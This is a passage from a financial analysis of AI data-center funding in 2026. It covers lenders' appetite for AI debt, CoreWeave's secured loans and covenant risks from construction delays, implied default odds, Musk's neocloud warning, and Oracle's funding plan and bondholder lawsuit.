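| Separate company's bonds | About 6.6% for Hyperion | Already raised, but only for that site |
| Bonds repaid from rent | Usually lower than a construction loan | Unavailable until the site opens |

A supplier can also help by waiting for payment, as Nvidia already does for up to two months.

### Slok's shortage of capital

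Apollo's Torsten Slok, who complained in October of a "shortage of capital," thinks the problem extends beyond any one borrower. Savers have only so much to lend each year. If governments and AI companies both try to borrow more, interest rates rise until some borrowers give up, probably including the weakest AI companies.

Slok worries about the supply of money, but he is not predicting that AI will fail. *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (Kotlikoff, 2026), an economist's podcast page, says AI is on track to account for more than half of America's net domestic investment by 2028. That would be a very large share for one industry, which helps explain his concern.

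Investors have to find new money each year for both the American government's deficit and new AI debt. The deficit is nearly $2 trillion a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* (2026), an August podcast with Slok as its guest. One of the hosts, Sebastian Mallaby, asked how a few hundred billion dollars of AI debt could upset a government bond market of almost $32 trillion. Investors already own that $32 trillion, so the deficit is the better comparison, and $600 billion to $680 billion of AI debt is enough to matter because it is about a third of the deficit.

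Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to agree. In August he suggested that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones, which would leave more buyers of long-term bonds for the government.

It is less clear how much AI has raised interest rates, but it is probably one cause among several. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concludes that AI investment "may be contributing" to higher global real interest rates (rates after inflation). Government bond yields in several rich countries are near their highest in two decades. But the Bank attributes the rise in Britain mainly to energy prices and resilient growth, which led investors to expect it to set higher rates. It puts more weight on politics and public finances in France.

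### The case that there is enough money

Lynam disagrees with Slok. "We're not concerned about access to capital for this theme," Lynam said on the bank's podcast, adding that the discussion would be about where companies borrow and at what price. The hyperscalers have low debts for their size, and private funds have trillions to invest. Lynam also argued that the hyperscalers' investments would still be worthwhile at a somewhat higher interest rate.

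Large technology companies have recently raised their spending plans by more than Musk's shortage would probably amount to. Analysts began 2026 expecting about $480 billion of capex from the five largest hyperscalers, according to the bond investor PIMCO (2026). By August the consensus for American hyperscalers was $794 billion. The two groups may not match exactly, but the increase was some $300 billion in about eight months. However, lenders prefer to finance growth rather than a late cooling system, and the hyperscalers paid for part of the increase with cash that is now spent.

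Both sides have a financial interest in the argument. Goldman earns fees when it sells AI companies' bonds. Apollo lends to AI companies and can charge them more when money is scarce.

Slok is right that everyone pays more to borrow, but lenders are not turning ordinary companies away. Government yields rose markedly between the Fed's last two reports, while spreads on investment-grade bonds barely changed and those on high-yield bonds rose only slightly, according to Yicai. Spreads on corporate bonds in general were still below their long-run median. This is partial evidence against a general shortage of capital, in which lenders could demand larger spreads from all kinds of companies.

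Bond buyers are more cautious about AI. Besides the wider spreads, Cailian Press reported that AI companies had to offer up to 0.18 percentage points more on new bonds in November than on their existing ones. Even if they had paid that on all $67 billion of the bonds they sold in one week, it would have cost them about $120 million a year. That is trivial for them, but the premium is a sign that buyers are nearing the limit of how much AI debt they want. AI-related borrowers accounted for about 31% of investment-grade bond sales by nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, Lichtenberg reported. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 market contacts, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

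Any shortage therefore looks more like a limit on how much AI debt investors will hold than a general lack of money. Such a limit is worse for developers than for hyperscalers. Ablon said that 17 of 23 bonds for data center joint ventures were trading at higher yields than when the borrowers sold them, so most of the buyers had lost money on paper. They will probably want higher yields or a more creditworthy tenant next time.

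Labia (2026), in *When do bond yields become too high?*, warned in September that a decisive rise above 5% in the yield on ten-year US government bonds could halt AI projects. The yield was about 5% when Musk posted his warning. But each extra percentage point adds only $500 million a year to the interest on the $50 billion borrowed for a one-gigawatt site, which should earn about $14 billion a year after electricity costs under a typical long-term contract. An increase of one or two points would not stop a well-financed project, though it could stop one that already pays 15% interest.

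The Fed's data end on October 28 and the record week of bond sales came in early November, so neither shows how lenders responded to the worst of the fall in AI shares. How lenders react to a delay at an important site is also more relevant to Musk's question than how willing they are to lend in a good week.

In September, Oracle warned the New Mexico campus's developer that it might postpone its lease payments because the project was running late. Spreads on bonds for other data centers that Oracle planned to rent jumped that morning, then fell part of the way back by evening, according to Peck. A developer trying to borrow that morning would have paid more because of a delay at someone else's site.

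## Companies that depend on AI income and borrowed money

Higher borrowing costs most hurt companies that have to borrow again for every new site, as most neoclouds do. They borrow against each customer's contract to buy that customer's equipment. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has filed its loan agreements with American regulators, so readers can trace how a delay in finishing a building would affect it.

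### How a neocloud pays for its chips

CoreWeave first signs a multi-year contract with a customer such as Meta. It then sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and own the chips. The subsidiary takes out a loan and draws it in stages as equipment arrives. Once the equipment is running, the customer pays into the subsidiary's account. Lenders get their money from that account first, and CoreWeave gets what is left.

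*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares seven of these loans clause by clause. The lenders finance 60% to 90% of the equipment's cost, and the parent must provide the rest. The parent also pays the interest on its own bonds and guarantees most of its subsidiaries' loans.

A CoreWeave subsidiary can borrow much more cheaply when it has a strong customer. CoreWeave's own credit rating is junk, but in March 2026 one of its subsidiaries arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion with an investment-grade rating. *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026), a press release from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised CoreWeave, describes this as the first such rating for a loan backed by computing equipment and a customer contract.

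To keep growing, CoreWeave's parent company needs its share of the money for the next site before the last one has paid for itself. CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its subsidiaries borrowed only about $8 billion of that, and the other $17.9 billion was vendor financing and the parent's own borrowing.

Some loans also last longer than the customer contracts that back them. CoreWeave arranged a loan in August that runs for about five years, while its customer contracts average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). When those contracts end, CoreWeave will have to rent out the chips again at the market price.

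### From a late building to a canceled order

Suppose a subsidiary borrows $700 million at 8% to help buy $1 billion of chips and repays it over five years at $14.2 million a month. It expects to receive $21 million a month from its customer after running costs. The lenders require this income to be at least 1.35 times the loan payments. CoreWeave's August loan has the same minimum, which takes effect by the end of 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The other figures are invented. The table, in millions of dollars, assumes that the lenders check this ratio over the first full year and that loan payments start on the planned date even if the building is late.

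| Delay | Income in the first year | Loan payments | Income ÷ payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 170 | 1.48 |
| One month | 231 | 170 | 1.36 |
| Two months | 210 | 170 | 1.23 |
| Three months | 189 | 170 | 1.11 |

A two-month delay breaks the loan condition even though the subsidiary still earns more that year than it owes. The trouble could then spread to the rest of the company:

1. The subsidiary owes $14.2 million a month before its customer pays anything. If the parent has guaranteed the loan, it has to cover those payments.
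2. After a missed condition, lenders can usually refuse to lend more. They often agree to overlook it in return for a fee or a higher interest rate.
3. If the delay is serious enough for the customer to cancel, the lenders may also keep cash that would otherwise go to the parent. Four of CoreWeave's loans allow this.
4. The parent now has less money for its share of the next site. It has to borrow in its own name at a much higher rate, or postpone the order.

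According to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), OpenAI can also cancel an order after a 30-day delay caused by events outside CoreWeave's control and recover any prepayment for services it has not used. CoreWeave will probably have spent much of that money on construction by then.

Even if a customer is willing to wait, CoreWeave may not be able to reduce its loan payments. Under one of the older loans, it can't lower them by changing a customer's contract unless the lenders agree. Some of the newer loans are more flexible. Repayments on the $8.5 billion loan, for example, start separately for each site.

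CoreWeave says it is meeting its loan conditions, and it hasn't disclosed any refunds, canceled contracts or cash held back by lenders. It also got through its one well-documented delay, in Texas in 2025, fairly easily. It cut its revenue forecast for the year by about $150 million and its capex forecast by about $8.5 billion, based on the midpoints of the ranges that Fortune (2025) reported. Part of the capex cut was an accounting effect, because CoreWeave doesn't count equipment as capex until it is in service. But lenders were much more willing to lend to neoclouds in 2025 than they are now.

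### Musk's October warning

On October 25, 2026, four weeks before his post about the cash shortage, Musk wrote on X that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without "substantial revenue independent of AI data centers." He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" for more than 200 neoclouds and said that not many would survive.

Musk was agreeing with Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist who had called neoclouds poorly funded and disorganized. Palihapitiya expects unused computing capacity to become a problem in 2027. Feeley (2026) points out in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that Palihapitiya also owns land with a power supply, which could become more valuable if weak builders fail.

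Musk has a bigger stake. In the same post, he wrote that SpaceX was able to close its $40 billion debt deal for chips because it had an investment-grade rating and income from rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. He expects to repay most of the debt early, according to Wheatley's *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up* (2026). Bloomberg reported the same day that the lenders were still discussing the price, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk predicts mass extinction for AI cloud companies*. The roughly $44 billion that Apollo helped arrange by November 20 was probably the same deal in its final form.

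SpaceX also rents out compute, so it competes with neoclouds for customers, chips and power. If many neoclouds fail, SpaceX will have fewer rivals for all three. Musk said SpaceX did not intend to buy any neoclouds, but it could still benefit from their failure.

A delay would hurt SpaceX too. It leases some of its chips from a company that Apollo manages, and each quarter it pays a twentieth of the chips' cost plus interest, reportedly even if the equipment fails. On $40 billion of chips, that would be $2 billion a quarter before interest. Notes backed by SpaceX's leases yield 8.26%, compared with 5.85% on Meta's five-year notes, so lenders evidently see SpaceX as the riskier borrower despite its other income.

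Musk was right that lenders had become much more cautious. Earlier in October, Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citigroup while it waited for the junk bond market to reopen after the US midterm elections, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Such a short loan is risky for a builder because a site that opens a few months late may not be earning money when the loan is due.

But "almost entirely" was too strong, as CoreWeave showed within six weeks.

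### CoreWeave's finances

Osmonbekov used CoreWeave's June accounts to illustrate the pressure on neoclouds. The company has since reported its third quarter:

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |
| Debt at the end of the quarter | $35.6 billion | $46.9 billion |
| Debt due for repayment in 2027 | $6.2 billion | $11.0 billion |
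| Revenue | About $2.6 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$5.7 billion | −$7.5 billion |

The September debt includes $4.2 billion that CoreWeave borrowed that month by selling bonds that investors can exchange for shares. CoreWeave had $5.5 billion in cash at the end of June, which would not have covered its spending over the next three months.

Demand for CoreWeave's computing capacity was strong. The company said its prices rose about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. By the end of September, it had more than 1.7 GW of power running, its original target for the end of the year.

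CoreWeave was paying for equipment even faster, though. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company took some deliveries early, which pushed its capex for the quarter to $14.5 billion, at least $1 billion more than it had forecast. But it did not raise its year-end forecast of 1.85 GW of running power. It has contracts for 4.6 GW in all, so it is buying equipment while most of the power it needs has yet to come online, which is the situation Musk described in November.

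Interest cost CoreWeave $846 million in the quarter, more than twice its adjusted operating income of $379 million. This comparison makes its cash position look worse than it was, because operating income is calculated after depreciation, which uses no cash. CoreWeave's operations brought in about $2 billion in cash after interest, but without customer prepayments, which were slightly larger than that, they would have used a little cash.

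CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told employees in October that the company's backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations" (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). The backlog is nearly three times the debt, but CoreWeave also has to pay for power, rent and staff from that money. Before it can earn much of the backlog, it has to buy more chips, mostly with new loans.

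In November CoreWeave said it would sell no more unsecured bonds at current yields through 2027. Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that the company expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. In *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, Wheatley (2026) reported that chief executive Michael Intrator said customers and suppliers such as Nvidia would provide most of the money CoreWeave needs in 2027. That funding would make CoreWeave less dependent on bond investors.

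On December 7 CoreWeave announced another $9.5 billion, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, broke down as follows:

- A subsidiary is borrowing about $4.35 billion against a contract with Meta.
- Jane Street, a trading firm that is also a CoreWeave customer, is paying $3 billion for shares and for warrants, which give it the right to buy more shares later at a fixed price.
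- Other investors bought about $650 million of shares.
- A new customer is prepaying more than $1.5 billion.

CoreWeave now says it has funded its existing contracts through 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*). If that is right, a severe shortage next year would probably slow its growth before threatening its survival. But the claim does not cover new contracts, and CoreWeave may have to refund some prepayments if it delivers late.

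The Meta-backed loan also tests CoreWeave's reply to Musk that lenders don't treat all neoclouds alike. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the loan, and the subsidiary will pay three percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). In November, CoreWeave had expected the loan to yield 7% to 7.5%, while CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2031 yielded 17.9% on November 25.

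So lenders do distinguish between borrowers, but here they mostly trust Meta, the customer. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so the loan nearly passes Musk's test, except that the income from outside AI belongs to the customer instead of the borrower. A neocloud whose customers are all AI startups would find it much harder to get such a loan. Even with Meta's contract, the subsidiary is paying 0.75 percentage points more over the benchmark than the subsidiary that borrowed in March.

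### What 60% odds of default mean

In mid-October, credit default swaps on CoreWeave implied a chance of more than 60% that it would default within five years. A swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and if the borrower defaults, the seller makes up the loss. Traders turn the premium into odds roughly like this:

*yearly chance of default = yearly premium ÷ share of the debt that lenders would lose*

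Traders often assume that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default. An annual premium of 10% of the insured debt then implies a one-in-six chance of default each year. The chance of avoiding default for five years is 5/6 to the fifth power, or about 40%, so the chance of default within five years is about 60%.

The implied odds depend heavily on the assumed loss. The same premium implies odds of 49% if lenders would lose 80%, and 76% if they would lose 40%. Nobody knows what used AI chips would sell for in a bankruptcy, so the loss assumed for CoreWeave is little more than a guess.

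The odds are also likely too high as a forecast. Sellers charge more than they expect to lose, because they want to be paid for taking the risk. Some buyers already own CoreWeave's bonds or shares and will pay extra for protection, which can push up the premium when there are few sellers.

If CoreWeave defaulted, it could keep running its data centers in bankruptcy while its creditors negotiated. The 60% chance of default is spread over five years. On the same assumptions, the chance in 2027 alone is about one in six, which is still alarming for a company with $132.5 billion of signed contracts.

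CoreWeave's strong results reassured bond investors only briefly. The 17.9% yield in late November was about 13 percentage points above the yield on government debt, which implies roughly 70% odds of default by the same arithmetic. Both figures predate the $9.5 billion announcement.

### Gartner's prediction, and what has happened since October

On October 14 the research firm Gartner predicted that 80% of neoclouds would stop operating by 2030 because of cost pressure and because their business models don't set them apart. Many neoclouds rent out the same Nvidia chips, so they compete mainly on price, and a company that pays 15% interest can't easily undercut one that pays 6.5%. Gartner also expects data centers across the industry to earn too little to cover their costs.

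According to TechSpot, Gartner predicted that neoclouds could stop operating "independently." That would include companies that merge or sell themselves, whose chips would keep running under new owners. Gartner's figure is also a share of companies, not of chips, so if 160 of 200 neoclouds disappeared but the other 40 owned most of the chips, customers might hardly notice.

Gartner's prediction gives only limited support to Musk's November warning. Gartner expects weak businesses to fail within about four years, while Musk expects a cash shortage in 2027.

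No wave of failures seems to have started yet. On November 23, Kulp (2026) still treated a neocloud failure as hypothetical in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, and no large neocloud appears to have defaulted or merged by early December. But six weeks is a short time, and small private companies can run out of money without much publicity.

### How a failure would spread

If a neocloud failed, its customers would probably keep most of their compute. An expert whom Kulp interviewed said the assets "don't go away," though a new owner would probably charge a different price. CoreWeave's subsidiaries make this more likely because each has its own chips and contract, and the lenders have a strong reason to keep the chips running so that the customer keeps paying. Customers who prepaid for a site that never opened would be much worse off, because they would have to wait with other creditors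 for a refund.

If CoreWeave failed, those who lent to the parent without collateral would lose the most. The subsidiaries' lenders have first claim on the chips, but Feeley argues that chips lose value faster than neoclouds repay their loans. He cites a 57% fall in rental prices for Nvidia's H100 between late 2023 and October 2025. Prices have since risen, at least at CoreWeave, which said those for its older chips, including the H100's generation, rose 30% to 50% in the third quarter. In this market, a lender could rent out one failed company's chips fairly easily. But if dozens of neoclouds failed together, their lenders would all need customers at once, and prices would fall again.

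Chip makers would lose future orders and some of the money they are already owed. CoreWeave's vendor financing grew from $4.2 billion to $6.9 billion in the third quarter. Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January and has promised to rent capacity from other neoclouds. On October 14, when a chart of CoreWeave's bond yields spread on X, Dell's shares fell about 11% and AMD's nearly 6%. Shares of other neoclouds fell more than 10% that day, which might have made it harder for them to sell new shares even if nothing had changed at their own sites.

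All of these losses would make it harder to raise money, but canceled orders would also reduce how much the industry needs. Under a typical long contract, a three-month delay to $1 billion of equipment costs its owner about $70 million in missing income. Canceling the same equipment before paying for it saves $1 billion. Builders could therefore offset a three-month delay to all their purchases by canceling about 7% of them. CoreWeave plans $37 billion to $39 billion of capital spending this year. If it and two companies of similar size stopped buying for a year, they would need over $100 billion less, which is at the low end of the industry's likely shortfall.

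Mark's spiral of delays and cash shortages leaves out this saving. The spiral better describes half-built sites, where the owner has already spent most of the money and gets nothing back by stopping. The saving also disappears if another company takes over the order. When Microsoft buys chips that a neocloud can no longer afford, the industry needs as much money as before, but a company that can easily borrow it now pays.

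## Oracle's financing plan and its defense

Oracle falls between the rich hyperscalers and the neoclouds. It earns steady profits from databases and other software, but it also borrows heavily to build data centers for a few AI companies, above all OpenAI. On November 20, 2026, Oracle wrote on X that it had secured "all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI." Musk posted his warning about a cash shortage the next day, so Oracle was not replying to him. WebWire, a press release service, republished Oracle's text on November 23, which makes the order easy to confuse, but a note from Oracle at the bottom dates the information to November 20.

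Oracle's post seems to have been an attempt to rebut news reports before they were published. It said that any media reports that "will come out" and contradict it would be "incorrect and wrong." Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, noted that Oracle posted the statement at 4:01 p.m. in New York, a minute after the stock market closed, and did not say which reports it meant. But Oracle also called any further private talks with vendors "just additional options," so it probably expected a story about needing more help from a supplier. Its shares rose as much as 3.3% that evening. Oracle does not appear to have commented further on its funding in the following two weeks.

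### A contract almost as large as the company

In September 2025 Oracle signed a five-year contract to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion of compute. That averages $60 billion a year, compared with Oracle's total revenue of $67.4 billion in the year to May 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced plans for 4.5 GW of new capacity with Oracle. If the contract covers that capacity, OpenAI will pay about $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt, which is within the $10 billion to $20 billion that customers pay under long contracts.

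Oracle has to spend most of the money before OpenAI pays. In fiscal 2026, which ended on May 31, 2026, its operations brought in $32.0 billion, but it spent $55.7 billion on capex, leaving free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion (Oracle, 2026). Free cash flow had been only slightly negative the year before.

Oracle still reported a profit of $17.0 billion for fiscal 2026, up 36%. It deducted only $7.62 billion in depreciation, the part of its equipment's cost charged to that year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That was less than a seventh of what Oracle spent on new equipment and buildings.

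In June Oracle told investors for the first time how quickly it expected to earn its $638 billion backlog. Babu and Nellis reported for Reuters that Oracle expected about $77 billion in the first 12 months and another $217 billion over the following two years. More than half would therefore arrive after mid-2029, a year after Oracle expects its heaviest spending to end. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, told them that demand was real but "the funding question is getting harder, not easier."

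### The plan of October 28

Oracle tried to settle that question at a meeting with investors in Las Vegas on October 28. Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*, set out the plan:

- Oracle would raise at most $20 billion more from outside investors through fiscal 2030, half by selling shares and half by borrowing. The limit excludes refinancing and a separate $20 billion share sale that Oracle had already finished.
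- Free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028.
- Free cash flow would reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029, and from then on Oracle would pay for its own growth.

Only the first of these is a commitment, and the other two are forecasts. Even if they prove right, Oracle may well spend more than it brings in for nearly all of 2027, the year Musk warned about, because the second half of fiscal 2028 doesn't begin until that December.

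The $20 billion was part of a plan Oracle announced in June to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, half of it through the earlier share sale. Oracle told investors in October that it meant to stop there. Hilary Maxson, its finance chief, called the remaining $20 billion "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle." Cailian Press (财联社), in *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), reported that analysts had expected free cash flow to remain negative even in fiscal 2029. Oracle's shares rose 10.73% that day, to $144.54.

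Oracle then used the full limit in five days. On November 2 it sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each and about $10 billion of bonds, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). At the October 28 price, selling about 17 million fewer shares would have raised the same $10 billion. The bonds pay 7% to 8.65% a year, while a typical hyperscaler pays about 6.5%.

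Oracle has now used the whole limit, which has to hold until May 2030. Its record on such statements is mixed. In June it said it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, but it sold those bonds less than five months later. The June statement was an expectation rather than a promise, and the $40 billion total did not change. Perhaps Oracle saw a chance to borrow before conditions got worse, which would have been sensible given what happened to AI shares later that month.

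Ehsan wrote that the case for the plan would fail if Oracle raised more than the limit or if its shares fell toward $115, their lowest price in a year. The shares closed at $107.18 on December 2. A low share price doesn't reduce the cash Oracle has already raised, but it would make exceeding the limit more expensive.

The target for fiscal 2029 also depends on Oracle spending less. Oracle expects capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive in second half of fiscal* (2026) tied the improvement in free cash flow to the decline that follows. Revenue has to grow very fast at the same time. Oracle expects at least $90 billion in fiscal 2027, up about a third, and is aiming for at least $225 billion in fiscal 2030. To get there, it would have to grow by about 36% a year for three more years, which is only slightly faster than this year's growth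 but gets harder as the company gets larger.

### Spending of $90 billion and a bill of $70 billion

Ehsan puts Oracle's fiscal 2027 capex at $90 billion to $95 billion, while the Executive Brief's *Oracle plans $55.7B capex for fiscal 2026* gives $70 billion, which it calls "net." The most likely explanation is that the larger figure counts all the equipment Oracle will buy, while the smaller one excludes the $20 billion to $25 billion that customers or suppliers will initially finance.

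Oracle still buys the chips that customers prepay for, so they count toward the $90 billion or more. It probably excludes chips that customers supply themselves from its capex. By June, the two kinds of contract together covered $75 billion of hardware.

Customer prepayments seem to have greatly increased Oracle's cash flow in its latest quarter, which ended in August 2026. Oracle reported operating cash flow of $23 billion, more than its revenue of $19.3 billion. Operating cash flow rose by about $15 billion from a year earlier, while revenue rose by only $4.5 billion, and early payments are the obvious source of most of the difference. Free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, and without the extra cash it might have been closer to minus $20 billion.

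Oracle doesn't have to pay interest on customers' prepayments, but customers who prepay for chips will pay less once the chips are running. Some of the revenue Oracle expects in fiscal 2028 and 2029 will therefore bring in no new cash, because Oracle has already received and spent the money.

The difference between operating and free cash flow in the same results implies that Oracle's capex was about $28 billion in the quarter. That is 30% of its budget for the year, so Oracle will exceed its own forecast unless it slows to about $22 billion a quarter for the rest of the year.

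### Money that the limit doesn't count

Vendor financing is the least clear part of the plan. Oracle says it is in place, but did not give an amount, supplier or repayment date in its November statement. With two years to pay for chips, Oracle could absorb a three-month delay in opening a site, but with only a few months, the bill could come due before OpenAI's first payment. Long supplier credit can also make free cash flow look better, because accountants generally treat the later payments as debt repayment, not capex. Oracle could therefore meet its fiscal 2028 target while still paying for chips it received in 2027.

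Developers borrow to construct many of the buildings that Oracle rents. About seven weeks after Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, banks lent $38 billion for two data centers in Texas and Wisconsin meant for OpenAI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), bondholders complained that Oracle had obtained these loans. Yet Oracle counted only $43 billion of new debt for fiscal 2026, the sum of the September bonds and another $25 billion that it sold in February. The $38 billion was evidently not on its books, presumably because developers were the borrowers.

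Bank loans for buildings that Oracle needs total $56 billion, including about $18 billion for the New Mexico campus, compared with the $125 billion that Oracle itself owed before November. Even if Oracle is fully funded, a developer could run out of money before finishing a building, leaving Oracle with chips on order and nowhere to put them. In December 2025, Blue Owl, which had financed Oracle's largest data center projects, reportedly withdrew from a $10 billion deal because of Oracle's spending and debts.

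Kessler Topaz, a law firm representing investors in a case against Oracle, reports Blue Owl's withdrawal on its page *Oracle Corporation*. The firm also cites $248 billion of lease commitments that Oracle disclosed in late 2025, spread over 15 to 19 years. Once all the leases have begun, they will cost roughly $13 billion to $17 billion a year. The greatest risk comes after the OpenAI contract ends, because the leases last at least ten years longer. Oracle will need OpenAI to renew or other tenants to take over buildings designed around today's chips.

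The limit also excludes refinancing, which makes sense because replacing an old bond brings in no extra money, but the new debt carries higher interest. Oracle's interest bill was $1.4 billion in the quarter to August, an annual rate of about 4.5% on its debt. Replacing $10 billion of that debt at November's rates would add $250 million to $415 million a year. Oracle can afford this if investors keep buying its bonds. It still has an investment-grade rating, though the lowest of any hyperscaler. Losing that rating would make refinancing much harder, and Oracle lists keeping it among its priorities.

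### Abilene, Shackelford and New Mexico

In its November statement, Oracle described progress at two sites in Texas. It called its Abilene campus "nearly complete" and said OpenAI had trained Astra, its latest family of models, there. Oracle was also building a campus of about a gigawatt in Shackelford County. The campus had all its permits, and Oracle expected to hand over racks of Nvidia's newest chips, Vera Rubin, within weeks.

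That is good news about Shackelford, but it doesn't cover the stages that worried Musk. Oracle didn't say how much of the campus had power. Even if the racks arrive in December and testing goes smoothly, OpenAI is unlikely to pay much for them before 2027. The new generation of chips may also have early faults, as Nvidia's GB200 racks did.

Oracle did not mention New Mexico, where its campus, Project Jupiter, has had more trouble. In the summer of 2026 the state's land commissioner rejected part of the plans. Oracle's September warning to the developer was a notice of force majeure, meaning events outside a company's control that can excuse it from meeting a contract on time. It did not cancel the lease. Peck quotes the bank RBC, which wrote that Oracle's own view of the risk had "shifted enough to warrant legal cover." Oracle insisted that the project was on schedule, which is hard to reconcile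 with sending the notice.

The notice was a prudent way for Oracle to protect its own cash. Johnathan Owen, who manages bonds at TwentyFour Asset Management, pointed out that a company doesn't want to pay rent on a building that doesn't exist yet. The developer and its banks then bear the cost. Oracle's rent was supposed to cover the interest, which at 8% would be $120 million a month once the developer had borrowed the full $18 billion.

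Oracle's bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar after news of the notice. Part of that discount comes from rising interest rates rather than from events in New Mexico, since old bonds with low rates lose value when rates rise, and 30-year bonds lose the most. But the price of credit default swaps on Oracle's debt, which reflects fear of default, also rose that day.

Oracle needs many more sites to open on time. It plans to add 7 GW, bringing its total to more than 10 GW by May 2028. If all 7 GW is due by then, Oracle has to deliver about 1 GW in each of the next seven quarters. That is slightly more than in its best recent quarter, the one to August, when it delivered 0.85 GW, almost three times as much as in the quarter before.

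### How much delay the plan can absorb

Oracle's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much cash it will have left at the end of November 2027, just before it expects free cash flow to turn positive. The estimate adds the $19.9 billion raised in the November sale to the $36.4 billion of cash that Oracle had beforehand. It assumes that Oracle pays $70 billion a year for equipment, refinances every debt that falls due, and keeps paying its dividend, which costs about $6.2 billion a year.

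The left column of figures assumes that operating cash flow, excluding prepayments, stays at the fiscal 2026 level of $32 billion a year. The right column assumes that it grows in line with revenue to about $43 billion. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | No growth | Growth in line with revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cash after the November sale | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Free cash flow, September 2026 to May 2027 | −32.6 | −21.9 |
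| Free cash flow, June to November 2027, at the same yearly pace | −19.0 | −13.7 |
| Dividends | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Cash left | −3.1 | 12.9 |

The first case is too pessimistic, because Oracle's cloud business is growing quickly and the new sites should bring in more cash during 2027. The second is more realistic and supports Oracle's claim. Oracle could reach December 2027 without selling more shares or adding to its debt. But $12.9 billion is a small reserve for a company that spends $70 billion a year, and Oracle needs to keep some cash to operate.

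A gigawatt that opens three months late costs Oracle $3.3 billion in revenue at the OpenAI contract's average price, or perhaps $3 billion after it saves some rent and electricity. About 4 GW should open between September 2026 and August 2027, at 1 GW a quarter. If all of it were three months late, Oracle would lose about $12 billion and have almost nothing left. If the average delay were 1.6 to 2 months, as Goldman Sachs' figures suggest for the industry, Oracle would lose $6 billion to $8 billion, which it could survive.

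Oracle could also respond to a shortage by delaying its chip orders, if suppliers agreed, or by suspending its dividend. The vendor talks that it dismissed as "just additional options" might also help. As a last resort, Oracle could break its own limit, though by then its sites would be late and its share price lower.

"Fully funded" reasonably describes Oracle's plan if sites open roughly on time and OpenAI pays. Oracle has raised the money it said it would, but it has not shown how much delay the plan allows for. On these numbers, that allowance can't be much more than three months at every site.

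### What the bondholders allege

On December 2, 2026, Justice Andrew Borrok of New York's Supreme Court, a trial court, refused Oracle's request to dismiss a lawsuit over how the company described its borrowing plans. Borrok did not decide whether the allegations are true. The plaintiffs, a group of bondholders that includes the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan, are suing over the $18 billion of bonds that Oracle sold in September 2025, about two weeks after it signed the OpenAI contract.

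*Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the bondholders' two main allegations. They say that Oracle was already planning to borrow much more when it sold the bonds, and that its offering documents misled them by warning only that it "may incur additional indebtedness in the future." They point to the $38 billion of loans that followed. Oracle has a fair answer if developers took out those loans, though the bondholders could reply that Oracle's promises to pay rent made the loans possible.

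The bondholders also allege that Oracle hid how heavily it depended on OpenAI, which they say accounted for about $300 billion of the $455.3 billion backlog Oracle reported for August 2025. Oracle had attributed the jump in its backlog to "certain significant cloud contracts." According to a reading of the decision that Ehsan cites, Borrok wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" in this way. That is encouraging for the bondholders, but at this stage a judge generally decides only whether the complaint would make a valid case if its allegations were true.

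The bondholders sued under the Securities Act of 1933. They need to show that the documents misstated or left out something important, but they generally don't have to prove that Oracle meant to deceive anyone. The defendants include Oracle, its chairman Larry Ellison, its former chief executive Safra Catz and 16 banks that sold the bonds.

The case is unlikely to cause a cash shortage by itself. Damages under this law generally depend on how far the bonds have fallen in price. If the $18 billion of bonds had lost 10% of their value and Oracle had to cover the entire loss, it would pay $1.8 billion, and probably not for years. Oracle's shares fell only 1.88% on the day of the ruling.

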